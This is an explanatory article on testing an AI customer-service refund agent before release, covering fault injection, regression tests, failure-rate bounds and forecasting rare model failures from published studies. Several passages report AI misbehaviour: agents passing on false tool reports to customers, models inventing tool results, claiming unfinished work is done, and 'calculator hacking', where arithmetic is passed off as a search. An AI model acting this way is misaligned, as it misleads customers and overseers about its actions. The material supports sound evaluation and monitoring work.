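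In one of their four faults, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation. In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Of those 101 runs:

- 57 never saw the unchanged reservation
- 27 saw it only after first using the false information
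- 17 saw it before

Of the 44 agents that relied on the false report and saw evidence against it at some point, only 17 had that evidence in time, so it would be unfair to say the other 27 ignored it.

The remedy for the 84 runs in which the evidence came late or never is to make the agent look earlier, which the harness can do by rereading the record after every change. He et al. tested the reverse by removing a cue to reread the reservation. The agent then reread it in only 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. The models also differed in how often they checked the reservation first. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the report every time.

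Another lookup would do little for the 17 agents that had already seen the record. In these cases the shop could change the model or the prompt, or have a program compare each reply with the order record before sending it. Agents also missed evidence in front of them in a second SSCBench fault, where the tool gave a return date that was impossible given the outbound flight in the same response. Agents used that date in all 149 runs, although a simple rule in the harness could have rejected it.

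He and colleagues also distinguish between preventing a mistake, retracting it and repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer stood by the false claim at the end. But if a refund agent discovers that it paid twice and apologises, it still hasn't recovered the $35.

Automated analysis had trouble with these distinctions. Even with a description of how the fault related to the evidence, the best method in the study succeeded in only 45 of 88 runs (51%) at finding the exact step where the agent first relied on the false information. Its success rate was 9% in runs where the evidence never appeared. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the agent had not relied on the false information. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent looked at the evidence in time will often have to read the trace.

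### Grouping and ranking the cases

Suppose the engineers confirm 40 failures in a uniform sample of 100,000 requests and group them by symptom. The double refunds all end up in one group, even though some may come from the stored order record and others from the model retrying without checking. The stored record may also cause the candidate to tell customers that a completed refund hasn't gone through. If the engineers group the failures by cause instead, those replies go with the saucepan case. Rerunning the whole group after the fix then shows whether the engineers were right about the cause.

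They can then rank the groups by frequency and harm. With invented costs that include employee time, the list might be:

| Cause | Failures per 100,000 | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval check on a rarely used refund route | 2 | $400 | $800 |
| Model guesses between similar items | 20 | $20 | $400 |
| Harness returns an old order record | 6 | $45 | $270 |
| Prompt contains an outdated delivery promise | 12 | $2 | $24 |

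The missing approval check causes the fewest failures but the largest loss. A single serious failure can also justify an immediate fix, because its frequency is very uncertain and the next one may do more damage. If the engineers sampled some kinds of request more heavily than others, they have to reweight the failure counts before ranking the causes.

For later comparisons between versions, *CASPER* (2026) also recommends using groups of related cases that the model should handle uniformly well or badly. One failed case may be chance, and an average over all cases can hide a problem.

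### Turning a case into a permanent test

The saucepan test contains the starting state, the customer's message, the timeout and a check that exactly $35 has left the shop's account. It should fail on the old harness and pass on the new one. A language model can draft the test, but somebody has to confirm the expected result, because the draft could require a $70 refund for a $35 saucepan. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) generated tests from faulty changes to conventional software, with nobody checking them. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults became expected behaviour in the tests.

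One example is too easy to satisfy. An engineer could pass this test by blocking every second refund on an order, which would break legitimate refunds. The group therefore needs variants with different correct outcomes:

- The same timeout occurs with another item, amount and wording. The customer should get one refund.
- The payment service times out without having paid. The candidate should try again.
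- Two saucepans arrive dented, and the customer reports them an hour apart. She should get two refunds.
- An employee issues the refund between the candidate's two lookups. The candidate should not pay again.

The engineer who writes the fix should see only some of the variants beforehand. Testing the fix on the others will show whether it works beyond the examples it was based on.

Some of these tests can run without a model. Chawla and Koul replayed each of their six recorded incidents 20 times, taking every step from the record, and got identical runs each time. Such a replay can't test a fix, because the changed code never runs. When they ran the relevant step live and took the rest from the record, the tests failed on the unfixed code and on deliberately broken versions of the fix, and passed on the fix and on harmless edits.

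The shop could run the saucepan test after every code change, with a script in place of the model. Before a release, it should also run the test many times with the real model, because a single run would miss the fault 80% of the time if it came back at its old rate of 20%.

The shop can't use the saved cases to estimate how often the candidate fails in production, because the engineers kept only cases where something had gone wrong. If the candidate fails 8 of 400 saved tests, its failure rate on real traffic may be far below 2%, or above it if customers have started sending new kinds of request. Comparing versions on these cases can also be misleading. Suppose the shop saves 40 failures that each occur in 20% of attempts, then reruns every case once without changing the candidate. The candidate will pass 32 of them on average, which could be mistaken for a great improvement.

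## Judging readiness for release from shadow results

After the fixes, the shop runs the candidate on 30,000 fresh requests, drawn at random from recent traffic, and finds no wrong refunds. The candidate may still make some, because a sample can miss a rare failure by chance. Before the shop releases the candidate, it needs to know how common wrong refunds could be.

### What a clean run allows

As with rare cases in traffic, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N if the candidate fails on a share p of requests. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

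(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 10,000. At any higher rate, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop's agent could therefore handle three days' worth of traffic without a fault and still, once released, make one wrong refund a day on average.

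The bound also depends on how many failures the detector catches. If it catches only half of the wrong refunds, the shop sees them at half their true rate, and the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. A detector may also catch some kinds of failure more often than others. If it catches 90% of wrong amounts and 20% of false promises, then after 30,000 clean runs, wrong amounts could still occur in up to 1 in 9,000 requests and false promises in up to 1 in 2,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) handles graders whose accuracy varies by estimating their error rates separately for different groups of responses.

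A few failures raise the bound without making it useless. One failure in N runs gives about 4.7/N, and two give about 6.3/N.

A clean result is weaker evidence when it is picked from several attempts. Suppose the engineers test ten slightly different prompts on 30,000 requests each, and every prompt causes a wrong refund in 1 in 10,000 requests. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of showing no wrong refunds in its test, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If the shop picks that prompt, it should test it again on new requests before relying on the bound.

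### Why related conversations count for less

The rule of three assumes independent runs. But say the 30,000 requests came from 6,000 customers who each wrote five times. A customer with a damaged account record may cause the same failure in all five conversations, and a customer with an ordinary account may never cause it. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

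Here m is the number of requests per customer, and ρ measures how alike one customer's outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than different customers' outcomes) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 1, the 30,000 runs count as only 6,000 independent runs, and the bound rises to 1 in 2,000. If ρ is 0.25, they count as 15,000, and the bound is 1 in 5,000.

The engineers can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every outcome was the same. They have to estimate it from failures in earlier versions, or sample one request per customer and give heavy users more weight afterwards.

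Reruns raise the same problem. If the shop runs 3,000 requests ten times each, it learns a lot about failures that occur at random on ordinary requests. But the repeats add no information about a fault that every split payment triggers, so the bound for that fault stays at 1 in 1,000.

### Estimating what is still unseen

When a shadow run does turn up failures, they contain a clue about the ones it missed. Suppose the shop runs 40,000 requests and reviewers sort the confirmed failures into kinds. Some kinds occur dozens of times, and 12 occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure:

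kinds seen exactly once / number of runs = 12/40,000 = 0.03%

This is because any of the 40,000 runs could equally well have come last. The last run would have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in none of the other 39,999 runs. That is true of 12 runs, so the chance is 12 in 40,000. The next request has about the same chance of revealing a new kind of failure if it comes from the same traffic.

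At 10,000 requests a day, the shop should expect about three unfamiliar failures on the first day after release. The shop can't determine from this estimate whether any kind of unfamiliar failure is serious, or how many kinds there are. There could be 30 kinds that each occur once in 100,000 requests, or 3,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent draws from the traffic that customers will send after the release. If one customer sends the same odd request twice, a kind that should count as seen once counts as seen twice, and the estimate is too low.
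- The checks notice new kinds of failure. Kinds that every check misses don't count as seen once, so they don't enter the estimate at all.
- Reviewers sort consistently. If they treat a wrong mug and a wrong plate as different kinds, more kinds will appear once.

If 4 of the 12 turn out to be false alarms, the estimate drops to 0.02%. With so few cases, chance alone could also make it wrong by half. The Good-Turing estimate is zero whenever no kind of failure appears exactly once, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. After a clean run of 30,000 requests, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 1 in 10,000.

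### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Both calculations need many runs when the failure is very rare. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the shop would need three million clean runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use far fewer runs by measuring near misses.

An ordinary test records only whether a request failed. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how likely each request was to produce the failure, which they call its elicitation probability. A request with a 1% chance of failure will nearly always pass a single test, but it came much closer to failing than a request with a chance of one in a billion. The forecast then takes five steps:

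1. Convert each request's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and estimate for each the share S of all requests that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one request in n should exceed: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

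Suppose the shop measures how likely the candidate is to refund the whole order by mistake on each of 1,000 requests. The tenth-highest probability is 0.01% (10^−4), the highest is 1% (10^−2), and the eight between them lie on the fitted line. On that line, the exponent halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 10^−1, or 10%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−0.5, or 32%.

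Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

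For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model, which takes little compute. An agent's wrong refund results from many steps, so the shop would have to run each request repeatedly. Running each of 1,000 requests a hundred times takes 100,000 runs, which the shop could have used to test 100,000 different requests. A hundred runs also can't distinguish a probability of 0.01% from zero. In a smaller experiment that did use repeated sampling, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

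### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues assumed that customers would send the same mixture of requests after release as in the test. Even if they do, a small test may lack the rare requests that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows when this makes the forecast too low. The forecasting method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the measured points and the test set includes the kinds of request that turn out to be riskiest.

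The second condition fails in the case of the decimal comma that leads to a $15,000 refund. If one request in a million contains such a comma, a set of 1,000 almost certainly includes no such request. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary requests, and a line through them describes only how risk rises among ordinary requests. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the attempts to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

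With ten points, random error tends to make the forecast too high, and a bend in the line can make it too high or too low. However, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

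The researchers propose retraining the model so that its risks follow the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. Retraining needs care, because a model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. Without their usual safeguard, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a shop that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way.

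In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri add that Anthropic's straight line may reflect differences in risk between the prompts in a collection more than variation in one model's responses. If so, the shop would have to fit a new line whenever its traffic changes, even if the candidate stays the same.

### Running more of the risky requests

The shop has already used stratified sampling to give extra runs to requests with signs of trouble, which lets it observe failures instead of extrapolating to them.

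The method also makes a result with no failures more informative. If gift-card refunds make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 30,000 requests contains about 300 of them. Even if the candidate handles all of these correctly, it could still get up to 1 in 100 gift-card refunds wrong. If the shop instead uses 3,000 of the 30,000 runs for gift-card refunds and sees no failures, this bound falls to 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 of all requests. The bound for everything else rises only from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 9,000.

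According to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), the ideal design would concentrate its samples on the failures, but testers would have to know in advance which cases fail. In practice, they guess from past problems. Inputs with decimal commas, for example, get extra runs only after somebody has thought of them, so stratified sampling, like straight-line extrapolation, can miss failures that nobody anticipated.

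Another approach makes failures more common by altering the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) pushed a model's internal activity towards unsafe responses, then corrected their estimates for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

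The correction only works on failures that the altered model produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a batch of practical size can miss failures of the original model that the altered one rarely produces. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model and shifting effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. Both this method and the one from Angell and colleagues need access to the model's internals. Grouping the requests is more practical for the refund agent.

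### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made from replayed conversations with how models behaved after release. They used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and invented tool results.

They first checked whether the forecast correctly predicted if a failure would become more or less common with the new model. For comparison, they used a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right about the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts were right in 7 of 13 (54%). These 13 cases cover only the kinds of forbidden content that the hard prompts also tested. Across all 20 kinds, replay was right for about 84% of changes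 this large.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models being compared produced extremist content in response to the hard prompts, so the prompts couldn't show which model was worse. A test set on which every version scores 100% can't show which version is worse either.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of failure. This doesn't show that the forecasts were close to the actual rates. Some failures were over a hundred times as common as others with every model, so a forecast that only got this order right would correlate well, and one that was always ten times too low could correlate perfectly. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

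For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes and compared them with the simple assumption that each rate would stay as it had been with GPT-5.2. Overall, replay did no better than this assumption (p = 0.66, meaning that a result at least this good would occur 66% of the time if replay had no advantage). It had a smaller error for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, it won 8. The table has five of the 20, in cases per 100,000 responses:

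| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, replay predicted a threefold rise almost exactly, while assuming no change would have missed it. Most of replay's losses come from the fourth and fifth rows. For a team that wants to know whether a release will make something worse, a method that can predict a rise is more useful, even if it is no more accurate on average.

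Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, still without having seen the outcomes. The new forecasts at first gave a p-value of 0.20, but the researchers later found that they had miscopied one of the GPT-5.2 rates in a way that favoured their method. Correcting the error raised p to 0.66. A similar correction affected the comparison with rates estimated from the hard prompts. Replay still did better there (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

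### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the table is for calculator hacking, where a model does arithmetic in its browser and presents it as a search. The answer may be correct, but the user is misled about where it came from. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

They report that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But they ran this check after the release, on one fairly common behaviour, and they call it limited evidence that the audit can find new problems. The evidence would be stronger if the audit had found a previously unknown problem that then appeared after release.

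Finding a behaviour also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its frequency. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of its GPT-5.2 level, but it more than tripled.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of any new kind. The researchers claim only that no new kind reached their threshold of 0.003%, nearly seven times that bound, because the audit may need ten examples to detect a new kind and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. A kind occurring at 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and rarely fewer than ten. The shop should make a similar allowance if its reviewers tend to dismiss the first few cases as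 oddities.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because customers' requests changed or because the test environment differed from production. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on old conversations from GPT-5.2 and new ones from GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between the two replays comes from the conversations, while the environment accounts for any difference between the replay on new conversations and GPT-5.4's behaviour in production.

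The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment but can't control what customers write. Errors from the requests and the environment can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were right.

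These results come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also forecast how a programming agent would behave, using simulated tools, but they don't report how the forecasts compared with what it did after release. The shop's agent depends on tools for nearly everything, so forecasts of its behaviour may well have larger errors.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. WildChat's collectors offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

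The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For kinds of misalignment, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's written reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, though this difference could be due to chance. Outsiders usually can't read that reasoning.

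A shop about to launch its first agent is in a similar position, because it has no recordings. It could use public customer-service conversations to look for common kinds of failure. But the customers in those conversations refer to orders that don't exist in the shop's database, so the shop would have to invent the records. Williams and colleagues also say that public data for agents would need its own validation.

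### Setting limits for the refund agent

The shop should write down its limits before the shadow run, because after weeks of work it is tempting to call any result good enough. The limits depend on the harm a failure does. For the refund agent, they might be:

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Needless question | 1 in 50 | Reviewers' estimate from a sample |
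| Wrong refund under $50 | 1 in 5,000 | At most 4 failures in 50,000 runs |
| False claim that the money is on its way | 1 in 10,000 | No failure in 30,000 runs |
| Refund above $200 without approval | Never | A block in the payment tool, and tests of that block |

Four wrong refunds in 50,000 runs are good evidence that the candidate's rate is below the limit of 1 in 5,000. A candidate at the limit would average ten wrong refunds in that many runs, and it would make four or fewer only about 3% of the time. But a maximum of four is strict, because a candidate with half the limit's rate would average five and pass only 44% of the time. With 200,000 runs and a maximum of 29 wrong refunds, that same candidate would pass about 98% of the time. These figures assume that the detector catches every wrong refund, and the shop needs more runs if it doesn't.

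Rejecting a candidate that misses the limit can leave customers with a worse agent. If a shop's production version makes a wrong refund in 1 in 2,000 requests and the candidate does so in 1 in 4,000, the shop could reasonably release the candidate while it works towards the limit, provided that the new failures are no more serious than the old ones.

For actions that the shop can't undo, no practical number of runs is enough. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs, or 300 days of the shop's traffic. The shop should block these actions unless they pass a check outside the model. The payment tool can refuse any refund above $200 that lacks an employee's approval code, and any refund to a card other than the one that paid. It can also hold smaller refunds for an hour so that an employee can cancel them. Engineers can test these rules by sending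 the tool hundreds of forbidden calls, because ordinary code treats the same call the same way every time.

The shop should still count the candidate's blocked attempts. A candidate that tries to make 30 forbidden refunds in 50,000 runs will cause real losses as soon as somebody misconfigures the block.

### What replayed requests leave out

A candidate can meet all these limits and still make customers give up, because none of them has read its replies.

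Customers may also start to use the agent differently. If the candidate can arrange replacements as well as refunds, people who used to phone an employee will ask the agent. Suppose replacements make up 2% of recorded requests, and the candidate fails on 1% of these and 0.1% of all others. The forecast failure rate is 0.118%. If replacements grow to 10% of requests after the release, the failure rate rises to 0.19%, although the candidate hasn't changed. The engineers can calculate the effect of such changes in advance if they keep a separate failure rate for each kind of request, but they have to guess how demand will change. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that their results don't show that forecasts stay accurate when a model gains major new abilities.

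### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets the shop check these things while few customers are affected. The candidate might first serve 1% of customers, with an employee approving every refund. It could then serve 5% for six days without that approval, then 25%, then everyone. The payment tool's blocks stay on throughout.

At 5% of traffic, the new version handles 3,000 requests in six days. Even if none fails, the rule of three only bounds the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, so this stage adds little to what 50,000 shadow runs showed about rare failures. But it can reveal that a forecast was badly wrong. Suppose the shadow test produced four wrong refunds in 50,000 runs, or 8 per 100,000, and the shop decides in advance to return to the old version if it sees two wrong refunds at this stage. If the forecast is right, the chance of this is only about 2%. If the forecast is 21 times too low,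 as OpenAI's was for calculator hacking, the chance is about 96%.

Smaller errors will usually get through. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, exactly at the shop's limit, the chance of two or more wrong refunds in 3,000 requests is about 12%. So the shop has to keep counting wrong refunds after everyone has the new version.

Other stopping rules can be simpler. A single refund that gets past a block should stop the release at once, whatever the forecast was. The shop can also compare the share of customers who give up under each version every day, since this happens often enough to measure at 5% of traffic. Returning to the old version doesn't recover money the candidate has already refunded, so the shop also needs a list of the candidate's refunds.

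### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

After the full release, the shop runs the same checks on real traffic, with the same grader and instructions. If it improves the grader in the meantime, it has to regrade the shadow runs. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release. Williams and colleagues recommend checking whether any important kind of failure was missing from the list, whether each known kind went up or down as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

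The shop handles 140,000 requests in two weeks. The forecast of 8 wrong refunds per 100,000 implies about 11, but the shop finds 28, which is 20 per 100,000. The difference could just barely be due to chance, because four failures in 50,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from 2 to 20 per 100,000.

The engineers then replay the 140,000 new requests through the candidate in the shadow environment, and it makes 14 wrong refunds, or 10 per 100,000. The rate on the old requests was 8, so the new ones are not much harder. The difference between 10 in the shadow environment and 20 in production is more worrying, since chance would produce a gap this wide less than 5% of the time. The real payment service probably does something that the sandbox doesn't, and the engineers should look for it in the 14 or so failures that occurred only in production.

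The shop can also use the comparison to decide how much margin to leave next time. If the actual rate of wrong refunds has been up to 2.5 times the forecast, a candidate should have a forecast of at most 8 per 100,000 to meet a limit of 20. One release is weak evidence for such a margin, so the shop should keep every forecast and outcome, including those for candidates it withdrew partway through.
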